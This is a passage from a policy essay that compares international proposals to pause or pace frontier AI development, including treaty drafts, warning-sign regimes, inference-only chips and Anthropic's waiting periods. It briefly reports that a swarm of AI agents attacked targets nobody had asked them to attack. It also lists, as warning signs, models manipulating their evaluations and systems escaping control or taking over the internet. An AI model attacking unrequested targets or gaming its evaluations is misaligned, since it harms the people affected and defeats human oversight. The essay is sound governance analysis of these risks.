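Another objection is that the United States may soon be powerful enough to ignore whatever it signs. MacAskill first replies that it might keep the agreements even if it doesn't have to, but rivals would then have to trust a promise that a rising power can't make credible. His second reply, that the treaties could include their own means of enforcement, is much better. For example, they could require further AI development to take place in an international collaboration. That could work if the collaboration controlled the computers before the pause ended, but the delegates would then have to set up a working institution within the month as well as write its rules.

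#### A very fast or very slow explosion

The plan suits an intelligence explosion that lasts months or a few years, which is MacAskill's best guess. If it took days or weeks, it could be far advanced before the delegates met. He thinks such speed very unlikely, and adds that with an agreement already in place, the pause could begin as soon as AI crossed the threshold. The pause would then cover the time between the panel's ruling and the start of the convention, but not the time the panel needs to reach its ruling. METR's inquiry at Anthropic took 11 weeks. At a doubling time of four months, time horizons would grow by about 55% during an inquiry that long, nearly three times the growth the pause would prevent.

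MacAskill sees no significant downside to calling the convention even if the explosion is slow, but this is too optimistic. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of a rival proposal, argues that a slowdown that comes too early or is badly run can leave the world worse off. It may use up the political will for a pause and part of the leader's advantage, while companies keep installing chips that will speed up progress when work resumes.

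#### A short lead

MacAskill expects the leader to be more than a month ahead, but accepts that the plan might fail if the lead is only a few months. Suppose the leader is three months ahead, time horizons double every four months, and the rival refuses to pause. The leader's time horizon is about 1.7 times the rival's when the convention opens and 1.4 times when it closes a month later. If the lead were only one month, the rival would have caught up by then. With most plausible leads, the leader could pause for the promised month and stay ahead, but each further month would shorten the lead by another month. MacAskill would like the convention to be able to run longer, which would almost certainly require the rival to pause too.

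Another objection is that the plan would make no difference, because leaders who see the explosion coming will act without it and leaders who don't will refuse to pause. MacAskill replies that advocates can make it more likely that leaders notice and respond well. He could have added that a government that notices may still have no draft treaty, panel or agreed place to meet, all of which the plan would supply.

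### What can negotiators do in a month?

To show that specific treaties can succeed where broad bodies such as the League of Nations struggled, MacAskill cites four examples. All of them took far longer than a month:

| Treaty | Start of negotiations | Opened for signature | Time taken | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965, first American draft | July 1968 | Nearly 3 years | March 1970 |
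| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | December 1986 | September 1987 | 9½ months | January 1989 |
| Marrakesh Agreement, founding the World Trade Organization | September 1986 | April 1994 | About 7½ years | January 1995 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980, first working group | January 1993 | Nearly 13 years | April 1997 |

The starting dates are partly a matter of choice, because diplomats had discussed all four subjects before. Still, the quickest of the four negotiations took more than nine times as long as MacAskill's convention would last. It dealt with one group of chemicals, while MacAskill's delegates would have ten categories to cover, with an average of three days for each. It also built on a general convention that states had adopted in 1985, much as Cass-Beggs and colleagues would like to do with AI.

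Negotiators can finish quickly when earlier talks have settled most of the issues. In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators took less than two weeks to finish a treaty banning most nuclear tests, after years of discussion had narrowed their differences. The conference that completed the United Nations Charter in 1945 lasted two months and started from a draft that the great powers had prepared the year before. Negotiators might be able to choose between finished drafts in a month, but they are very unlikely to be able to write them in that time.

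MacAskill hopes that AI will make the delegates dramatically more efficient. It could help with drafting, translation and working out the consequences of a clause. But treaties also take a long time because governments hold out for better terms, and AI doesn't change that. The delegates might also distrust the AI's advice, since the best systems would belong to companies whose future the convention was deciding.

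#### What the month saves

METR estimated that the best public models of early 2026 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. If that horizon doubled every four months, it would reach 14 hours after one month, a rise of 19%, and 96 hours, or 12 eight-hour working days, after twelve months. If the talks took as long as those for the Montreal Protocol and AI development did not pause, the horizon would be about 62 hours when the agreement was signed.

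Slower growth makes little difference over one month but a large one over a year. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, put the doubling time for AI capabilities at seven months in software development and five in cybersecurity. At those rates, 12 hours would grow to about 13 and 14 hours respectively after a month, and to about 39 and 63 after a year. Growth could be much faster in an actual explosion. At ten times the pace of a four-month doubling, 12 hours would grow to about 68 in one month.

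At the current pace, the pause would prevent very little progress, so the United States would give up little by pausing, but nearly all the pause's value would depend on what the delegates agree. The calculation also assumes that the pause stops everything that makes models better. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports modelling of a six-week delay to the first and largest stage of a model's training while research continued. The delay put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks that estimate is slightly too low. A month without large training runs could therefore achieve almost nothing if human or AI researchers kept working.

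Outsiders would also have to verify the pause, and they can't do that from satellite images while data centres keep serving customers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), it would take one or two years to prepare equipment that could show a rival government what a data centre is doing. Countries would have to install it long before the panel ruled, or the condition that they "verifiably pause" would exclude almost all of them.

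### Three other ways to arrange the talks

Other proposals time the talks differently. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, proposes drafting treaties now so that they are ready for use in a crisis. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs and on what has to slow down when those signs appear. Plan A, in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, is a detailed scenario in which the United States and China agree to develop AI slowly and openly.

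| Design | What starts the response | Does work stop during the talks? | What happens if the talks fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's convention | An expert panel's ruling | Yes, for one month | American companies can resume |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | A crisis | Only where a government uses its own powers | International bodies and governments act separately |
| Wagman | Agreed warning signs | No, because the talks come first | There is no shared brake |
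| Plan A with a pause first | A decision to pause as soon as possible | Yes | Work resumes as slowly as competition with China allows |

### Treaties prepared for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues believe an enforceable agreement is out of reach for now. In their view, the United States sees no reason to bind its industry by treaty, and China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training methods. If they are right, China could not meet MacAskill's condition for attending. They expect governments to act only when the harm from doing nothing becomes too great, perhaps after AI failures freeze the financial markets or a system escapes human control.

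Governments would then need a text to sign, so the paper recommends drafts with a fixed core of main obligations and enforcement rules, plus separate modules that negotiators can match to the crisis. The drafts would also set red lines and specify which measures take effect when each one is breached. The model is an amendment to the Montreal Protocol that limits hydrofluorocarbons, a group of greenhouse gases. The United States led work on a full draft years before governments were ready to agree, which allowed them to adopt it fairly quickly in 2016. MacAskill's convention needs the same kind of preparation, whether or not governments wait for a crisis before holding it.

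The paper also compares past crises to find out why some led to lasting rules. The 2008 financial crisis did because it hurt all the major powers, experts broadly agreed on what had gone wrong, and institutions with the authority to act already existed. The COVID-19 pandemic was just as urgent, but governments disputed its origin, blamed each other and distrusted the experts, and it led to few lasting international mechanisms.

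By these standards, a panel's ruling that AI has crossed a threshold would be a poor basis for agreement. It would hurt nobody at first, and it would help the leading country more than the others. Experts would probably disagree about it, as METR and Anthropic disagreed about the pace of research. MacAskill hopes that a formal announcement can give politicians a shock that usually requires a disaster. These cases provide no evidence that it can, but none of them tested a panel set up in advance for that purpose.

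The Chatham House design calls for talks after a disaster, so it is much better suited to a crisis that leaves governments able to respond. Governments can survive a financial crash and study it afterwards, but if people permanently lose control of an AI system, there may be no negotiations.

Some measures would not need a treaty and could go ahead if the powers still fail to agree. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to crashes caused by AI, and a United Nations office could prepare procedures for cross-border incidents. Wilkinson and colleagues also want each government to define its own conditions for using emergency powers. These fallbacks are useful because a rival can't veto them. But the international bodies can act only within their mandates, which do not include stopping a training run at a private company.

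### Warning signs and brakes

Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. She doesn't think the United States and China will trust each other or agree on surveillance, censorship or military AI. But neither would benefit from losing control of systems that can copy themselves or build their own successors, so she would begin with that risk.

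Her warning signs include:

- rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does on its own;
- more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations;
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities;
- unusual increases in the use of computing power;
- ways of working that leave people much less able to see what autonomous systems are doing.

When these signs show that a dangerous capability is approaching too fast for safeguards to keep up, companies would have to slow or pause specified steps before it arrives. Governments would already have negotiated these requirements, so nobody would need to organise a convention during an emergency. This design also relies least on a single measurement, because a rise in several signs at once is more convincing than one contested score.

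Deciding when the brake should apply is harder. Judging whether AI is moving "faster than safeguards can keep up" requires knowing how fast safeguards can move, and there is no accepted way to measure that. The two governments could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether to brake. They would need either a numerical threshold for each sign or a panel like MacAskill's to weigh the signs together.

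Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She would aim to make cheating easy enough to detect, and the penalties severe enough, that both sides do better by complying. In her old field, for example, the task force publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks become more cautious about dealing with them. That pressure works well on countries that depend on foreign banks, but it is hard to think of a comparable penalty that would deter the United States or China.

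This design would fail early if the two governments couldn't agree on the signs. They would then have no agreed way to slow or stop AI development when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, and each would have to decide alone what to do. But they would know this before the crossing, while there was still time to try something else.

### Plan A and the pause before it

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published Plan A in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a forecast. In its scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 to pause the development of new models. The pause does not shut down existing models, according to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*. Development then resumes under a limit that both countries raise together, and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

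According to Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author contributed to the plan, the two sides would check on each other by jointly controlling the supply of new chips, tracing existing ones and moving them to data centres that the other side can audit. The planners expect to find about 98.5% of existing chips. They think China might agree because it shares many of the same fears and is behind, so an enforced tie would suit it. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* doubts that leaders would cooperate like this and likens the plan to a fairy tale.

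The group does not want to wait until 2029. Lifland writes that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. The result could be Plan A or an outright halt like the one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. This reverses MacAskill's order of events. Because the pause would not depend on measuring a threshold or persuading a panel, no one could delay it by disputing a test. But the United States would give up progress before most politicians could see why, a problem that MacAskill's threshold is meant to avoid.

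If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. This fallback is more careful than MacAskill's, but it sets no deadline for the talks. If only the United States has paused, China gains ground for as long as the talks continue, and its intentions may stay unclear for a long time. American officials would have to decide when waiting longer was too dangerous, while companies urged them to restart. A deadline, or a rule that the pause continues only while China also stops, would make it harder for either government to exploit the delay.

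Plan A also provides for a deal that succeeds and later collapses. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites a co-author's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously weakening within ten years, or about 7% a year if the risk is spread evenly. By the time a deal collapsed, both countries would own far more chips than before, and a renewed race could be more dangerous than the one they had stopped.

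The planners propose putting the new chips where their owners can't defend them. The United States would build its data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each side would destroy its exposed machines so that the other could not seize them, and both would be left with smaller stocks of chips agreed beforehand. Both would therefore lose most of their new computing power, whereas the end of the INF Treaty left the United States and Russia free to build the banned missiles.

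That should discourage a government from leaving casually. It might not stop one that had secretly kept a larger stock, or that thought the agreed stocks favoured it. The arrangement also depends on each government destroying the machines during a crisis, when its generals would be asking to keep them.

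## Draft agreements that halt development first

MacAskill's convention and Plan A both use a pause to reach a deal under which AI development continues. Under other proposals, the deal itself halts development. The most detailed of these is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a full treaty text with commentary that four researchers at MIRI published in November 2025. MIRI was still promoting it the following May in its *Summary* (2026).

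### Stopping when the danger point is unknown

MIRI argues that development should halt first because nobody can locate the point past which people could never regain control, or even reliably predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do. MIRI therefore wants to stop at a level that has so far looked safe, and argues that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt.

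This uncertainty alone would have been a reason to stop at any earlier stage, including GPT-3. The argument for halting now also depends on how dangerous the next step is and whether tests could give warning in time. If, for illustration, the point of no return is equally likely to fall at any of the next twenty generations of models, building the next one without a usable test carries a 5% risk. With a test that always gave warning one generation ahead, a government could safely build nine or ten more generations on average, and an immediate halt would give them all up. The case for halting now is therefore strongest if tests are poor, and the disagreement over whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold suggests that they are.

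Other reasons for halting early don't depend on tests. *AI Breakout Time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that existing models already speed up work on their successors, so the last fifth of the way to dangerous capabilities will take less time than the fifth before it. The higher governments set the threshold, the less time they have to catch a violator. MIRI adds that delay lets chips spread and gives states time to build secret data centres.

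Delay would also make a ban on training less effective, because a capable enough model could do much of AI research without further training. In August 2025 MIRI thought existing models were not obviously capable of this, and it wrote its draft mainly to prevent training. AI has probably contributed to Anthropic's recent acceleration, which makes that assumption doubtful. By MIRI's reasoning, a treaty signed at the end of 2026 might need closer supervision of running models than the draft provides.

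### What the draft forbids

The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that a chip performs.

| Amount of training | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, more than 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
| More than 10²² FLOP but within these limits | Developer reports code and data beforehand; American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve in writing |
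| Up to 10²² FLOP | No oversight |

The main limit is below the computing power that leading developers already use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴. People could keep using these models, since many are freely available and nobody could recall every copy. MIRI would rather limit capability directly, but it limits computing power because governments can check that before a model exists. It describes all its figures as guesses that need further study.

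To enforce these limits, states would have 120 days to move any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities. Sixteen of these Nvidia chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Inspectors, cameras and measurements of electricity use would show what the chips in declared facilities were doing. Operators could also connect chips with cables too slow for large-scale training but fast enough to run models. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

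#### Why the draft also restricts research

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that even a low limit on computing power would not stop progress by itself, because data and algorithms keep improving. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continued for three years, 16 chips could do what had taken 432. Inspectors would eventually have to watch home computers, which MIRI considers morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

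The MIRI draft therefore restricts research into more efficient AI chips, better ways of training general-purpose AI, and training methods that spread work across hidden sites. For the most dangerous topics, states would also have to prevent funding, teaching and publication. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, could continue if it did not advance general-purpose AI.

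Governments would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. MIRI estimates that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. That is few enough for governments to watch many of them. But forbidden research is harder to detect than a forbidden data centre, because it may need only a few people and ordinary computers.

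Even a complete ban on new training would leave some room for progress. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP can reach frontier performance if its operator uses more computing power to run it, by having it attempt a problem many times, reason longer or use tools as an agent. MIRI's commentary would extend the research restrictions to algorithms for running models, and officials would retest permitted models for unexpected abilities. Officials could then tighten the rules, though they might find a new method only after others had used it.

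### What still needs agreement

Once the treaty was in force, training above the limit would be a breach whether or not the resulting model was dangerous. The draft assumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so an accuser would not have to prove intent. The halt would have no end date, so it would continue if the powers could not agree on when to lift it.

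Almost everything else depends on an Executive Council that at first consists only of the United States and China. The council acts by consensus, and either member can veto decisions of the technical body that runs the treaty. In an emergency, the head of that body can immediately change the training limits, the size allowed for unmonitored chip clusters or the boundaries of restricted research. These changes lapse after 30 days unless the council approves them, so the country most hurt by a new restriction could end it by withholding approval.

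The same problem affects complaints. An accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. After that the council has no deadline. If it orders an inspection of a suspected site, the host must grant access within 24 hours, but the order needs the consent of every council member. The text doesn't suspend an accused state's vote, so China and the United States could each block an inspection of a secret site on their own territory, while smaller states could not. This veto matters most at undeclared sites, where a secret project would be, because inspectors would already be at the declared ones.

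Under the draft, inspecting an undeclared site would need the consent of both powers, but any member with credible evidence could take military action against the site without asking the council, which would review the action afterwards. A better rule, modelled on the snapback of sanctions on Iran, might be to let inspections go ahead unless both powers voted to stop them.

#### The talks before the halt

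The draft also cannot halt development until states agree to it. MIRI sketches a possible path in which the United States and China first make joint declarations, exchange information and open secure communication channels. They lead negotiations on the training ban only in the third of six stages. The halt would come before a known crossing, but models might pass the danger point while states are still negotiating.

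A government could act alone while it negotiated, but MIRI estimates that an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes an American pause as a stopgap until other rules allow training to resume. The pause could require companies to use all their computing power to run models for outside users, which would stop new training and prevent companies from using their best models for internal research.

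### Two designs from 2023

In October 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Member states would enforce a cap on computing power everywhere else, and the design included an emergency stop. Unlike the MIRI draft, MAGIC would let a small group keep learning how more capable systems behave, which could help governments decide when to relax the cap. But the consortium would also be building systems that MIRI wants nobody to build yet, and a mistake there could be as dangerous as one inside a company.

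The same year, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed coordinated pausing by AI developers. If one company's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, that company would stop certain work and notify the others, which would pause related work. They would resume only after analysing the problem and meeting agreed safety conditions. The scheme could be enforced through public pressure, a contract between companies, a shared auditor or a legal requirement, so it could begin without a treaty.

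A company that fails a test has less reason to hide the result if its competitors must stop as well. But a company that has fallen behind might welcome a failure, since it would also stop the leaders. The scheme also makes unnecessary pauses more likely for each developer, because one developer's false alarm stops them all. If five developers each had an independent 5% chance of a false failure in a given year, the chance of at least one unnecessary pause affecting all five would be about 23%. Alaga and Schuett also recognised that competitors who agree to stop work together may violate antitrust law.

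### Chips that cannot train

In an October 2026 working paper, more than two dozen researchers, including the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, propose that manufacturers stop making chips capable of training new frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. These chips can run existing models but lack the operations needed for practical large-scale training. Holliday told Nautilus, in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, that the pause might last ten years.

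The plan relies on a supply chain with few alternative suppliers. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it gets its mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a Mint article that shares three authors with the paper, argues that controls at a few such points could support a pause. Some of the new chips could have an approved model's structure and weights built into the circuit. Such chips already exist, but few customers want them because the models go out of date quickly. A pause on new models would make the chips a better investment.

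#### What the hardware would decide

Once inference-only chips had replaced the old ones, nobody would have to declare that a threshold had been crossed or order a halt. The chips would limit training whether a person or an AI system attempted it, which would block recursive self-improvement through new large models. A later government that wanted to resume training would have to restart production of chips capable of it and wait for them to be made. That delay would make the commitment easier to believe than a promise the next president could cancel in a day.

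The hardware would help least at first, while the old chips were still running. Governments would have to find those chips, register them and check their use until replacements arrived. Fithian says tax and sales records would reveal most of them, but the tools for checking what chips are doing need more development. During those first years, the plan would need much of the same inspection as the MIRI draft.

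Governments would also have to agree to stop producing the old chips, choose which models the new ones could run, and decide how to end the pause. If a model was built into a chip's circuitry, a fault discovered after approval would be hard to correct. The plan allows for internationally supervised "scientific preserves" where researchers could still use training-capable chips for declared projects. Governments would have to agree on who could work there and what they could train.

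#### Could it last ten years?

Training GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips and probably four to six months, according to Fithian. He argues that nobody could easily disguise a project of that size as some other use of the chips. He adds that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. Better algorithms could weaken this argument considerably. If they halved the computation required each year, then after ten years about 100 chips could repeat Astra's training in the same time. At the threefold annual improvement that MIRI cites, about two chips would be enough.

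Algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a halt, because researchers would have far fewer chips for experiments. At an annual improvement of 1.5 times, repeating the training would still take about 1,700 chips. These figures are also for a model that already exists, and training a much more capable one would take more. But they show that the effectiveness of a ten-year hardware pause depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve, as Mint acknowledges. Inference-only chips might even speed up that improvement if companies used them to run automated researchers. A pause of that length may therefore need research restrictions as well.

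### Objections and replies

#### False alarms

A standing halt needs no test result to begin, so a faulty test can't start it by mistake. But the whole halt could be unnecessary. If the point of no return is far away, the world might give up decades of progress, and the ban would prevent people from discovering how far away it is by training larger models. Enforcement under the draft could also produce false alarms. An intelligence agency might mistake a permitted data centre for a secret project, which could lead to an attack.

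#### Lost benefits

MIRI accepts that its draft would mean forgoing useful AI and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. It replies that existing services could continue and that officials could exempt safe uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. On 14 September 2026, the first trading day after Amodei and others called for a slowdown, Nvidia's shares fell 3%, AMD's 4% and Intel's 6%, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). But an analyst quoted in the article expected no material slowdown in growth, because current models could still serve customers. Neither the share prices nor the forecast measures the cost of a ten-year ban. The largest loss might be the medicines and other discoveries that more capable models would have produced.

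How much the world would lose from a halt also depends on how long it takes to make AI safe. Some companies hope to automate safety research with AI, and if that works, a short pause might be enough. MIRI replies that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, while stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust with it. This is a reason to doubt a quick solution, but it doesn't show that the work would take decades. MIRI itself thinks a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially.

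#### Secret projects

MIRI thinks intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with about 10,000 H100s. It is unsure about those with 1,000, and expects those with fewer than 100 to be quite hard to find. By the draft's figures, 1,000 hidden chips could complete a banned 10²⁴ FLOP training run in about 12 days. Repeating Astra's training on 1,000 of the chips OpenAI used would take at least 33 years. A small secret project could therefore break the treaty quickly, but it wouldn't come close to the frontier unless it also had much better algorithms.

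The two kinds of cheating could reinforce each other. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that inspectors can check only the chips they monitor, so a state could develop better methods in one hidden data centre and use them in another. Software could scan the prompts and outputs of running models for forbidden research, but running a model takes relatively few chips, so governments would need to monitor nearly every relevant cluster to be confident of detecting it. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) acknowledges that even with access, governments may struggle to tell harmless activity from dangerous activity.

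Whistleblowers could fill part of the gap. The MIRI draft offers them and their families asylum and cancels any contract that would stop them from speaking. These protections would help most with large projects, where many people know what is happening, and much less with a few researchers working for a state that watches them closely.

#### Power over everyone else

A body that tracks chips and researchers could help governments suppress opponents. MIRI concedes this but argues that the present course is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. This argument favours a halt if superintelligence is near and its builders can control it. If superintelligence is distant, people would be accepting surveillance now to prevent a danger that is still far off.

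The draft would also give vetoes only to the United States and China at first. The inference-only plan might turn the owners of approved models into protected monopolists, and according to the plan, regulators would have to stop them from exploiting their position. A company whose model was built into millions of chips would have a strong reason to oppose ending the pause.

#### The use of force

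Under the draft, members could respond to a suspected superintelligence project with cyberattacks, chip seizures or military strikes, even if the target had not joined the treaty. They would be expected to try sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council first, unless time was short. An attacking member would have to state its aim and what would end the attack, and other members would agree not to retaliate. Abecassis, one of the draft's authors, describes the arrangement as a defensive military coalition, like those that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat.

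This resembles the threat of sabotage in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, but the treaty would state in advance which activities count as a breach, which should reduce misunderstandings between members. It would help less with non-members, which have not agreed to the terms and might treat a strike as an act of war. Carrying out the threat against the United States or China, both nuclear powers, could be as dangerous as the project it was meant to stop.

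Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that treaties of this kind fail. It notes that five recognised states had nuclear weapons when the Non-Proliferation Treaty was ratified and that four more have acquired them since. In its view, American protection did more than the treaty to persuade allies not to build the bomb. MIRI accepts that a similar record would not be good enough for superintelligence, because building it even once, anywhere, could endanger everyone, so its draft goes further than the nuclear treaty and explicitly provides for force. A state that withdrew would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and would still face attack if it tried to build superintelligence. North Korea left the nuclear treaty and built its weapons despite sanctions, so the deterrent would depend on whether members were willing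 to strike.

#### Starting again

The draft has no fixed test for ending the halt. MIRI suggests waiting for a field of safety research with years of success, broad agreement that its methods work, strong controls against misuse, and an internationally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. Leaders could add conditions on unemployment or concentrated power. Since the council acts by consensus, either the United States or China could refuse to end the halt until it received better terms, even if the technical problems had been solved.

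Safety methods that work on small models may also fail on larger ones, so researchers might need to train larger models before they could show that doing so was safe. The draft allows exceptions above the training limit for safety evaluations, and the scientific preserves in the inference-only plan could serve the same purpose. Either arrangement would bring back part of the risk the halt was meant to remove, and governments would have to decide how much to accept.

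## Proposals for waiting periods and thresholds set by an agency

Other proposals would let development continue, with a delay or a safety check between one model and the next, rather than halt it indefinitely. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI published the most prominent ones within hours of each other on 30 November 2026.

### Amodei's three steps and five principles

The Anthropic plan began in September, when Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned with human intentions, could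 take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers.

He proposed three steps:

1. Frontier companies give independent evaluators continuous access, roughly like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

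Companies would go on training models throughout. Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately.

Part 2 outlines legislation based on five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. This is stricter than Anthropic's earlier framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which would have developers engage an independent evaluator themselves. Embedded evaluators would check that safety practices worked as the company described them. The last two principles are a waiting period and a power to hold back models whose safeguards have not kept up with their capabilities.

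#### The waiting period

In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei argues that recursive self-improvement covers a wide range of activities, from using models to write code that filters data, which Anthropic has done for years, to a process that could run with no human involvement or understanding. He wants to draw a line between the two by barring companies, for an initial 60 to 90 days, from using a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve the capabilities of later frontier models. A qualified agency could extend this period substantially. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, reports that Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor from running out of control.

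Since the wait applies to every such model, nobody has to prove that recursive self-improvement has begun, which METR and Anthropic had difficulty doing. But someone still has to decide whether a model's capabilities are "significantly greater", and a company might avoid the wait by making many improvements, each too small to count as significant.

The wording of the ban covers only work on capabilities, so researchers could still use the new model for safety work, such as looking for its own flaws or building better monitoring tools. The boundary will be hard to enforce, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better research assistant.

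#### The power to block

Under the fifth principle, the government could block the training or deployment of a model whose capabilities exceeded certain limits without a matching improvement in safety and security, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei would also let the government block any release, training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. He wants a well-defined administrative process for these decisions so that officials can't make them arbitrarily or in secret.

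The effect of these proposals depends heavily on what counts as unacceptable. In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft of Anthropic's legislative proposal. It would allow officials to block only models that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Even with such precise thresholds, an agency would have to forecast the harm, and the company's forecast would probably be lower.

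### Which parts are automatic

| Part of the plan | What starts it | Who has to judge | If the agency does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | A much more capable model is ready | Someone must judge that it is much more capable; the wait then follows automatically | The company may use the model when the time is up |
| Longer wait | The agency decides that it needs more time | The agency | The wait ends on schedule |
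| Block for unacceptable risk | A test or assessment shows the risk | The agency, after a set process | Training or release goes ahead |
| Block above a capability threshold | A model passes the threshold and its safeguards lag behind | Officials can fix the threshold in advance but must judge the safeguards case by case | Depends on whether the law makes the company prove its safeguards first |

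The waiting period starts almost automatically, and by default it ends in the company's favour. To extend it, the agency would have to finish its assessment before then. METR's work at Anthropic took 11 weeks, longer than the shortest wait in the proposal. A study of a single model might be quicker, but only if the evaluators already knew the company well.

Anthropic's 14-day trial uses a fixed delay but involves no agency. It applies to each model that advances the frontier, and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) confirms that safety work is exempt. Anthropic decides which models qualify. The Straits Times reports that the company may lengthen the period over time, and because the trial is voluntary, the company could also shorten it.

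### How much time would six waits add?

The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that Anthropic will lose the ability to stop its AI after six more generations of Claude. A 14-day wait for each generation would delay that loss by 84 days. He assumes that no progress at all happens during a wait, and he thinks six generations may be a gross overestimate.

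That last assumption is generous to Anthropic, because its staff would still have the previous model to work with. They could also prepare experiments to run as soon as the wait ended. If research continues during the wait at a share *s* of its normal speed, then *n* waits of *d* days each add

*n* × *d* × (1 − *s*)

days. For six models, this gives:

| Wait for each model | Research stops | Research runs at half speed | Research runs at 80% speed |
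|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 42 days | 17 days |
| 60 days | 360 days | 180 days | 72 days |
| 90 days | 540 days | 270 days | 108 days |

The AI Futures Project has modelled the effect in more detail. Lifland reports that a wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every incremental improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. These estimates are very uncertain, and the model does not assume exactly six generations, but the delays are much closer to those on the right-hand side of the table than to those on the left.

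In September Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used it to advance alignment. Six 60-day waits would add almost a year if research stopped completely during them. If research continued at half speed, six 90-day waits would add only nine months, and each wait would have to last about four months to add a full year. So the waiting period alone would probably not provide the time he wants, unless the agency regularly extended it.

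#### When is the extra time useful?

Extra time reduces the risk only if people can learn enough from the models they already have to make the next ones safer. Amodei thinks this became possible recently. When others proposed a pause in 2023, he saw little point, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying them to prevent future misbehaviour would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn an almost endless amount from today's models about how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

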